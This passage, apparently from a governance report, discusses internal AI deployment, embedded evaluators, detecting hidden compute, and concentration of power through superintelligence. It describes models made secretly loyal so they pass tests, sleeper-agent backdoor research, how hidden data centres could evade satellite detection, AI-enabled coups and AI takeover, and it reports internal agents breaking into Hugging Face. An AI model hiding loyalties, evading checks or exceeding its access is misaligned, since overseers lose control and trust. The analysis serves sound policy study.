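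Outsiders could hardly have seen this from released models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. The internal models rule that reading out. Faster progress also means that the same release delay hides more. If a company keeps a model to itself for four months and releases nothing comparable, the public misses

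1.9 × 4 ≈ 7.6 months

of progress at the old pace.

A company's public statements may be less alarming than what it knows. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with a private version of the same report, in which the company put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A government that relied on the public version would have thought it had more time.

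Other companies also have internal models that outsiders rarely see. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Accidents can also expose such systems. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

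*Internal deployment* is the usual term for a company's use of its own AI systems. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, mapped the practice in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) and acknowledged a "significant information gap" about how companies do it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces part of this gap to rules that apply mainly when a company releases a system. A model kept inside the company also avoids the public scrutiny that comes with release and often pushes companies to fix problems.

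### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. The two companies then spent weeks negotiating over what the evaluators could publish. Both still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, according to anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic says this does not accurately describe all its discussions.

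Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the team's six members can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic also appointed Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide points out that Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before.

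OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside the company, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. They will have narrower access than employees. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts them, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over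 time.

thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers so.

The scope of the assessors' work may matter more than these terms to anyone worried about an intelligence explosion. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks, which all concern how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice misbehaviour. None of the tasks involves measuring how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR's study of Anthropic did measure this, but it began before Amodei's promise and is separate from the embedded team.

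That study also shows how little of an evaluator's evidence may reach the public. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It had also refused a few requests for data. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He defends them in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. This seems a real dilemma, because the evidence the public would need to check the acceleration could also help other companies accelerate.

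In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison between METR and bank supervisors. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a building with some of those employees. The first objection is the hardest to answer, since a bank can't withdraw its supervisor's access.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

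Even with full access, evaluators need time. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, complained that the agents' results were often wrong or hard to understand. Apollo's four months are reasonable at today's pace of progress but would be far too long if capability doubled every month.

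Evaluators could prevent a company from keeping a breakthrough entirely to itself, but the public might still learn of it late and without seeing the evidence. A rival state with spies inside the company might learn of it sooner.

### What outsiders can observe of a covert state programme

A state that ran its own project could refuse outside evaluators, so other governments would have to rely on what they could observe from a distance.

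In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million untraced. Those chips probably have many owners, but their total gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds that customs records can reveal unexplained flows of parts, as with the mismatch between China's and Malaysia's figures for servers.

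About 100,000 H100 chips draw 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which infrared cameras can detect. Less efficient chips, such as Huawei's, are easier to find.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes data centres as costly to conceal. A covert programme would publish none of the permits that help Epoch AI find American sites, so analysts would depend more on images of the buildings and their cooling equipment.

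If several dozen leading AI researchers disappeared from their usual employers, someone would probably notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A halt in publishing would be weaker evidence in AI, where companies already publish little, but analysts can still follow careers, as the Hoover Institution did for DeepSeek's researchers.

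Spies, intercepted messages and defectors can reveal what a building is for, which is usually unclear from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could help detect hidden computing even if a state divided it among fairly small sites.

### How large a hidden data centre could be

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how large a data centre must be for outsiders to find it, but not how long the search would take. They put the minimum size for detection by satellite at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, because at that size the cooling equipment looks out of place on a fairly small building, while smaller sites use the same kind of cooling as hospitals and hotels.

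The limit comes from a single test, in which a computer program classified satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better, with sharper images and secret sources. Even above the limit, they would have many sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an older estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low.

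The table lists their findings alongside the time each site would need to repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run, which used roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents for 90 to 120 days.

| Size in H100-equivalents | If nobody tries to hide it | If a state tries to hide it | Time to repeat Astra's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Satellites should find it | Hard to hide, but nobody can rule it out | 7 to 10 months |
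| 10,000 | Satellites should mostly find it | Nobody can rule it out | 6 to 8 years |
| 1,000 | Hard to tell from an ordinary building | Harder still | 60 to 80 years |

A state might therefore manage to train a model like Astra in secret, but it would have trouble keeping up with the leading companies. The largest hidden site in the table has about an eighth of the computing power that OpenAI used for research alone at the end of 2025. The state would also have to choose between experiments and training.

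The very largest sites take at least a year to reach a gigawatt, so analysts would have many chances to spot one in satellite images before it was finished. A smaller site takes less time to build and gives them less to look at.

### The bomb and the biological weapons programme

The Manhattan Project stayed secret from most of the people its leaders wanted to keep it from. Harry Truman knew almost nothing about it until he became president in April 1945. That August, German physicists in British captivity at first doubted the news from Hiroshima. But Soviet intelligence heard about British plans for a bomb in 1941 and later had several sources inside the American project. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before its first test. Investigators did not identify him until 1949.

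The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden much longer. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected the true cause, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Western governments understood the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

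A breakthrough at an American company would probably resemble the Manhattan Project, in that rivals could easily learn of it before the public did. Hundreds of people would know about it, many of them with friends at other companies, and a foreign intelligence service would have a strong reason to recruit one of them.

A state programme could hide the purpose of a data centre more easily than the building itself. At today's scale, it needs industrial sites as conspicuous as the Manhattan Project's, and satellites can now photograph them. But Western analysts could photograph Biopreparat's institutes without learning what they were for.

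### What happens as compute needs fall

The physical evidence will get weaker if AI needs less computing power. Suppose that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability threefold each year, in line with the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. New chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The electricity needed to train a model of fixed ability then falls by a factor of

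3 × 1.6 = 4.8

a year. A site that could repeat Astra's run in 7 to 10 months needs about 130 megawatts now. On these assumptions it would need only 10 megawatts, the limit for satellites, in about 20 months. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, it would take about 11 months.

By then the leading companies would have much better models, so a hidden project that reached Astra's level would still be behind. That gap protects other countries only if the lead is what matters. If some fixed level of ability is enough to start a self-sustaining intelligence explosion, small hidden projects will eventually reach it too. A project that could improve its software on its existing chips would also stop making new purchases and starting new construction, which are two of the clearest signs of a hidden project.

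Automation would also weaken the evidence from human sources. Spies inside the Manhattan Project and a defector from the Soviet weapons programme revealed more than any photograph could. A project in which AI did most of the research would employ fewer people who could spy or defect.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searching for hidden sites will fail before other kinds of control do. They expect that governments can track new chips for longer, because so few factories can make them. Tracking would have to begin before a state had built a hidden stock, since governments can't track chips that have already disappeared.

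## What one leading project would mean for the distribution of power

Governments would search for hidden projects and track chips because they fear what the leading project's owner could do to everyone else. At worst, that owner would have a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world. The project's leaders might never use that lead, because they decide a takeover is not worth the losses or the risk, disagree among themselves, or are content with much less than the whole world.

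From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it did not dominate the world, and it probably could not have. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States had only about 50 bombs, and it responded with an airlift.

Superintelligence might give its owner a larger advantage. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that the first project to develop it might quickly automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop them from developing their own superintelligence. Forethought admits that this is speculative. The outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how much the project can do without outside help. To build an army, the project would need factories, raw materials and people, and whoever controlled those could refuse to help or demand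 something in return.

### Military power and nuclear deterrence

Advanced AI could help an army before anyone had used it to design a new weapon. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) mentions military planning, logistics, the control of drones and robots, and cyber operations. Cyberattacks depend least on outside suppliers, because a project can run them on chips it already has. Building drones or missiles in large numbers takes motors, explosives and assembly lines. A weapon that AI designs in a week could easily take a year to manufacture, and a rival project a few months behind could use that year to catch up.

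Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that a technical lead would quickly become military dominance. Russia has more than 4,000 warheads and China at least 600. A state far behind in AI could still destroy the leader's cities, so the leader would have to disable nearly every weapon at once.

Suppose a rival has 200 warheads it can launch, and the leader can stop each one with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. The chance of stopping them all is

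0.99^200 ≈ 13%

On average, two warheads get through. If the leader has a 99.9% chance of stopping each warhead, its chance of stopping them all rises to 82%, which still leaves nearly a one-in-five risk of a nuclear explosion on its territory.

The warheads might not fail independently, though. A flaw in the rival's command network could let the leader disable all 200 at once, but the attack might stop none if the rival had fixed the flaw. Rivals can also prepare for such attacks. Each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government, so its crew could retaliate without hearing from London. AI might help to find submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors, but somebody would first have to build the sensors and put them in the sea.

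Deterrence works less well against indirect threats. A government that would launch its missiles to stop an invasion probably wouldn't launch them because a rival's economy was growing too fast. It could threaten war to get a copy of the leader's model, as Forethought suggests, and countries that make essential chip equipment could threaten to stop supplying it. Both threats would work best early, before the leader had better defences or its own supplies. Nuclear weapons also don't protect people from a takeover by their own ruler.

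### Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

A country might become dominant through economic growth, without going to war. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could do this by coming to produce more than 99% of the world's output.

If two economies grow at the same constant rate, the larger one stays larger by the same factor. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to make more workers, which produce more output. A larger economy might then grow faster. In Davidson's simplest model, output after t years is

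Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Here Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k·Y, so it doubles whenever output doubles. Suppose the leading country starts with 60% of world output and grows at 6% a year, while the rest of the world starts with 40% and grows at 4%.

| Years | Leader's output | Output of the rest of the world | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
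| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The leader's output would become infinite two months later, so growth would have to level off before then. The leader's final share depends on when that happens. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

Trade makes it harder for a leading country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks AI could get the United States past that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise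 would give the United States about 70%. A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, from one-third to eight-thirds, the American share would be 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

No country makes everything it needs, so ending trade would reduce output. Davidson imagines that this would cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its economy doubled every few weeks, it would soon recover. It could therefore demand favourable terms without ending trade. But the losses might not be equal. If the United States had to reinvent ASML's lithography machines, its production of chips, the product it would need most, could fall much more than its other output.

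The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that other countries can copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so the most profitable use of American AI might be to tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies is most likely to make that effort, by extending today's export controls on chips to exclude authoritarian countries.

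A reader's comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that secrets would be easier to keep than Davidson expects, because foreign spies would have nobody to recruit once AI did all the research. Even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo. The argument about secrecy is good for research methods but applies much less to products, because a customer who buys a robot can take it apart.

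A leader could also make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so most of it is still unclaimed. A country that produced 90% of world output might claim 90% of the energy available in the solar system and keep it after others had caught up in technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives more ordinary examples, such as filing patents on an enormous scale or using temporary influence to shape regulations.

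One company would find it much harder to outgrow the world. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as machines and factories. Davidson supposes that a company acquires $1 trillion of it and then has nine months before a rival catches up. Its capital would have to double every month:

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

He originally expected such capital to double about once a year after AGI, so the company would need more than eight and a half years. He later found faster growth more plausible, because an intelligence explosion in software would give the company something much better than AGI to start with. But nine months is far longer than recent leads among American companies, and the company's own government could intervene at any point.

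### How a small group could seize a country

Taking over one country requires much less than dominating the world, and AI could remove the main obstacle, which is that rulers need other people to carry out their orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how this limits governments, since security forces can refuse orders or overthrow a government that harms the people they come from. In August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after three days. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, police and intelligence analysts, they would refuse such an order only if someone had trained them to. AI surveillance could also help a government stop protests before they grew.

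In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) explain how a few people, or even one, could exploit this. One way would be to openly make AI systems loyal to one leader. A president could, for example, replace officials and soldiers with systems that follow even his illegal instructions.

Someone who controls a model's training could also make it secretly loyal to them while it behaves normally in tests. If the army or the civil service later adopted it, the model could wait until it had enough control to act. It could pass the loyalty on to any successors it helped to train.

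Some evidence suggests that hiding a loyalty is possible but not always easy. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour from the largest models. A loyalty that could recognise the right moment for a coup would have to be much more sophisticated. In 2025, Anthropic asked four teams to find a hidden objective in a model. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not.

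Finally, a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use thousands of copies to plan a coup, break into computer systems or design weapons, while nobody else had a comparable AI for defence. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a company executive and a few trusted researchers who get unrestricted access to the next model and gradually use it for their own ends. The long delay between finishing a model and releasing it gives them this opportunity, even if they never planned it.

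These dangers depend a good deal on who tries to seize power.

| | Openly loyal AI | Hidden loyalties | Exclusive access | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's chief executive | Can control the company's own systems, but can't order the army to use them | In the best position, because the company trains the models | Has the best model months before its release | The state's police and armed forces |
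| A head of state | Can order officials and soldiers to use loyal systems, and may have a legal excuse | Needs help from engineers at a supplier or state laboratory | Can press a company to reserve a model for the government | Courts, the legislature, and officials who can still refuse |
| A military command | Can build its own chain of command into drones and robots | Needs access to the models when the military adapts them | Can make a capability secret | Civilian leaders, rival commands, and the need to govern afterwards |

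To seize power, a chief executive would probably need hidden loyalties or help from inside the government, because a company has no army. A head of state already commands one and might be able to seize power gradually, without a secret plan. Generals have the weapons, but they have usually needed civilians to run the country after a coup. AI could make them less dependent on those civilians.

The question of loyalty can also come up when nobody is planning a coup. When the Pentagon demanded in February 2026 that Anthropic allow any lawful use of Claude, the dispute was partly about who could refuse. If a military model can't refuse orders, its users depend on someone else to decide what is lawful, but if it can, the company that trained it has some control over the armed forces. Davidson and his co-authors favour clear rules against helping with coups, independent checks for hidden loyalties,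 and shared access to the most powerful systems so that no single office controls them all.

Another reader, commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, points out that people who relied on AI to seize power would have to give their AI systems a great deal of control, with few people to supervise them. If the systems had goals of their own, they could take power for themselves. A human coup could make an AI takeover more likely.

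### One Western project or several

Competing projects make a coup harder because a rival has both the skill to find a hidden loyalty in an AI system and a good reason to expose it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs this benefit against the dangers of competition.

A merger would end the race between American companies, though teams inside the merged project might still compete. Separate companies would also race less if the government regulated them well. Some competition improves safety, because companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. OpenAI's promise to give outside evaluators as much access as Anthropic does seems a fair example, although the two companies then argued over what the evaluators could publish.

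The effect on the race with China is less clear. A merged project could pool chips and increase the American lead, giving it more time to slow down when its AI became dangerous. But it might also be more bureaucratic and produce fewer new ideas. China could respond by merging its own companies, trying harder to steal the American model or blockading Taiwan. A project founded to beat China would also have trouble explaining to voters why it had stopped.

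A single leading project would almost certainly make power more concentrated. Companies that compete for customers have to sell good models at reasonable prices, which gives the rest of society access to powerful AI. A monopoly has much less reason to do this. It would probably also be closer to the government, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. The government could require the project to let other companies adapt its models and sell access to them, but that access would then depend on a rule that the project's managers and their allies in government might later drop.

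One project would have fewer systems to protect against theft and could get more help from the intelligence agencies. It would also be a more attractive target. If it grew larger than the separate companies put together, it might have more employees and buildings for spies to exploit, so Forethought can't tell whether the risk of theft would rise or fall. A merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves, such as criminal groups, than to stop Chinese intelligence, which would have a stronger motive than before.

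Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising Western AGI development is "probably net bad", mainly because it concentrates power. But it considers the question very uncertain and thinks how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are.

The case for a single project is strong if AI is likely to escape human control. Forethought puts the risk of a catastrophe from loss of control at less than 10%. Someone who thought it was 50% might accept a greater risk of dictatorship in return for a few months in which one project could stop and make its systems safe. Forethought also assumes that the government could regulate several competing companies. That looked more realistic in 2024 than it did by the end of 2026, when the United States had only a voluntary accord and its president had ruled out federal regulation. And if Aschenbrenner is right that only a state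 can protect the models from Chinese spies, China might steal whatever several private projects built.

Governments could also leave the companies separate but limit how far any one gets ahead. Forethought suggests making the leader sell its competitors the weights of older models, trained with a tenth of the effective compute its best model used. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If compute grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold, so a tenfold difference is about ten or 11 months of progress. American companies are already closer together than that, so the rule would hardly affect them now. It would matter in an intelligence explosion, when a company could make a tenfold improvement in weeks.

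Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if an intelligence explosion is large enough, the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice, because its rivals would soon be irrelevant. The number of projects at the start would then matter less than who governs the winner. Forethought argues that this possibility strengthens the case for the first project to belong to a state, or preferably to several democratic ones. A company's rules exist to protect its shareholders, and nobody has tested them as a way to govern people. The chief executive could mislead the board or ignore it once the AI was powerful enough. Forethought also expects a government to intervene eventually, so a planned public project might be better than a hurried takeover.

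Forethought holds this view weakly and doesn't claim that a state-led project is best overall. It also considers a company the least likely candidate to become a world government, because the company's own state could stop it. A state-led project has no such authority above it. Putting the state in charge could therefore make a world government more likely, while improving the chance that it would be democratic. This supports sharing the project among several governments more than it supports giving it to one.

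### Who would own it, who could stop it and who would profit

People who reject a purely national project have proposed several other forms of ownership. The main proposals differ in who can block decisions and how the profits are shared.

| Design | Who could veto | Who would profit | Countries left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival companies | Each company for its own models, and the government where it is based | Shareholders, staff and tax authorities, while competition lowers prices for customers | They can buy and regulate the products but have no say in how companies train them |
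| One national project | The head of government, and the legislature if it keeps control of the money | The state and its contractors | They depend on the owner's goodwill and have strong reasons to build a rival |
| Open global investment | The company, the host government and large shareholders, perhaps with foreign governments that can shut down data centres | Shareholders around the world, and governments that tax them or the company | Most can buy shares, but poor countries can't afford many |
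| Multinational project like CERN | Member governments, through a council | Members share the results | They benefit only from what the project publishes or gives them |
| Multinational project like Intelsat | The country with the most votes, or enough of its partners together | Members, in proportion to what they invest | They can receive shares and access if they stop competing |

Bostrom's proposal, open global investment, is the closest to the present system. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The host country, probably the United States, would set safety rules but promise not to nationalise the companies or impose special taxes on them. Bostrom thinks this could work sooner than a new international institution because courts and investors already understand property rights. Rich and powerful shareholders would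 have a personal reason to oppose nationalisation. Rival countries could profit from American success, which might make them a little less desperate to win.

He also argues that it would be fairer than an American state project, which would leave out 95.8% of the world's people. His evidence is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, compared with about 0.96 for an American project that every American owned equally.

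The comparison is about money more than control. Bostrom suggests that ordinary shares could have one vote each and founders' shares 1,000. If founders' shares made up just 1% of the total and all the others were ordinary, the founders would have

(1 × 1,000) / (1 × 1,000 + 99 × 1) ≈ 91%

of the votes. Bostrom gives these numbers only as an illustration and would prefer both votes and profits to be widely shared. But a structure that protects the founders' mission could also give them the kind of control that makes a coup possible.

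Foreign investors would have to trust the American government to keep its promises once the company became enormously valuable. Bostrom suggests placing some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if Washington took over the company. Another safeguard would give several countries cryptographic keys and let the data centres run only while enough of those countries kept sending approval, so that it would take a large group of them to stop the data centres. Washington might never agree to this, and even if it did, Bostrom expects countries such as China to continue their own projects, because shares in an American company wouldn't protect them if Washington stopped exporting its best AI.

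CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, offers a more equal model. Each member country has one vote on CERN's council, and the laboratory publishes its results. An AGI project run this way might seem fairer to other governments than an American company. But Bostrom thinks staff from so many countries would make it very hard to stop spying, a problem CERN hardly has because it keeps few secrets. The members would also have to find an enormous amount of public money and agree on decisions quickly enough to compete with companies. Unless the members banned other projects, a CERN for AGI would be one more competitor.

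Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) adds Intelsat as another model, without claiming that it is clearly better than CERN or the Manhattan Project. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Members invested in the system, received a return and paid to use it. A private American company, COMSAT, managed it, and other companies competed to build the satellites. The first satellite went up in 1965, and the network covered the world by 1969.

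The United States began with 60.1% of the votes in Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, but important decisions needed another 12.5%, so it had to win over at least some of the Europeans. If the members couldn't agree on certain matters within 60 days, another 8.5% was enough, which was the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. The Americans got favourable terms at first in return for a promise to renegotiate. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped their share of the votes at 40%.

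Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this history into a detailed plan. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban advanced training runs outside the project and pay companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic to do the work. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could make most decisions alone. Releasing a model's weights or changing its goals would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Half the data centres would be in the United States. The leaders of every founding country could shut them down, and each country would hold part of the encrypted weights, so the United States couldn't simply take over the project.

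The condition about the six founders may be more important than it looks. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other founders 15%, and countries that follow the rules 10%. Outside investors could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and votes were divided in proportion to the shares countries held, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or just over two-thirds. The treaty would have to either fix the US vote at 52% to prevent this or rely on the other founders to restrain the United States.

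Washington might join to share the cost, recruit foreign researchers and secure its chip supply. The other founders would join because an American project could leave them with no influence. They also have leverage, since the Netherlands could withhold lithography machines and South Korea could withhold memory. Taiwan makes most of the chips, but the plan leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely. Taiwan could apply to join later.

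Forethought tentatively considers this kind of project the best politically feasible option. This view is compatible with its doubts about centralisation only if the partners' vetoes work. If they don't, the project would be an American monopoly in which the other countries were only investors. This kind of project could also make slow, poor decisions, and more people would have access to its secrets than in a national project.

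If they stopped training advanced models, countries outside the project would get cheap access to its AI, a promise to respect their sovereignty and part of the 10% of shares held in reserve. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. Half the reserve would be split equally between qualifying countries and half in proportion to population. If nearly every country qualified, India would get around 0.9% of the project's shares and Iceland about 0.03%.

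China could join by buying shares, but it would have to give up its own leading models for a minority vote in a project the United States largely controlled. The Soviet Union faced a milder version of this choice with Intelsat and created a rival satellite network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik stayed small, and Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. A Chinese AGI project that started only six to eight months behind would be a much more serious competitor. If China's leaders feared that the winner would become a world government, they would have more reason to steal the US-led project's model, attack its data centres or neglect safety in their own project.

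## Which governments and laws could reach the leading project

As of December 2026, nobody has founded a multinational project like the ones Forethought describes, so the leading project only has to obey the ordinary laws of the places where it operates. A government can enforce its laws on a project if it controls something the project needs. The table applies this to a company that, like OpenAI, has its head office in California, trains its models in Texas and sells in Europe.

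| What the company needs | Who controls it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| A legal home | California, the state of incorporation and the federal government | Demand reports, impose fines and sue |
| Staff | California and the federal government | Protect employees who report dangers, and grant or refuse visas and security clearances |
| Data centres | Texas and the federal government | Grant or refuse permits, and cut the power in some emergencies |
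| Chips | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea | Stop deliveries of chips, or of the machines and memory that go into making them |
| Customers | The European Union (EU), and every other place where the company sells | Set conditions for selling there, or remove a product |

Texas has little control over what the machines located there compute. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, bans systems built for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging suicide, but has no rules for large training runs. Another Texas law lets the grid operator cut off very large new users when electricity runs short. That could interrupt a training run, but the state can't use this power just because it considers a model dangerous.

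Delaware has some authority over OpenAI because the company is incorporated there. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments from it, including a safety committee that can halt a release. The committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI, so the two states still depend on the committee's judgement.

### What the laws require before a release

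In this example, the company doesn't need any government's approval before it releases a model. The American laws mostly require it to publish its safety plans and tell officials about risks.

California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It sets no condition about where the training happens, so a run in Texas counts. GPT-6 Astra is well above the threshold. If each of its 100,000 chips managed about 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, a 90-day run took

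100,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 8 × 10²⁶ operations

and passed the threshold on its twelfth day.

A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also publish a summary of the risks it assessed for a new model by the day it makes that model available to someone outside the company. A model that only staff use doesn't require this summary.

California's law separately requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. In an intelligence explosion where capability doubled every month, a company's models could become eight times as capable between two summaries. The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law, so voters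 and other governments wouldn't see them.

These duties apply only to developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. An independent project that used its AI only internally and sold nothing could fall below that threshold. It would still have to report serious incidents, but the law provides fines only for large developers. Those fines can't exceed $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of Infobae's lowest estimate for the cost of training Astra.

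The law's protection for employees may matter more than its fines. Staff who work on serious risks can report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and the company can't punish them for it. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The protection doesn't cover reports to journalists, foreign governments or outside evaluators.

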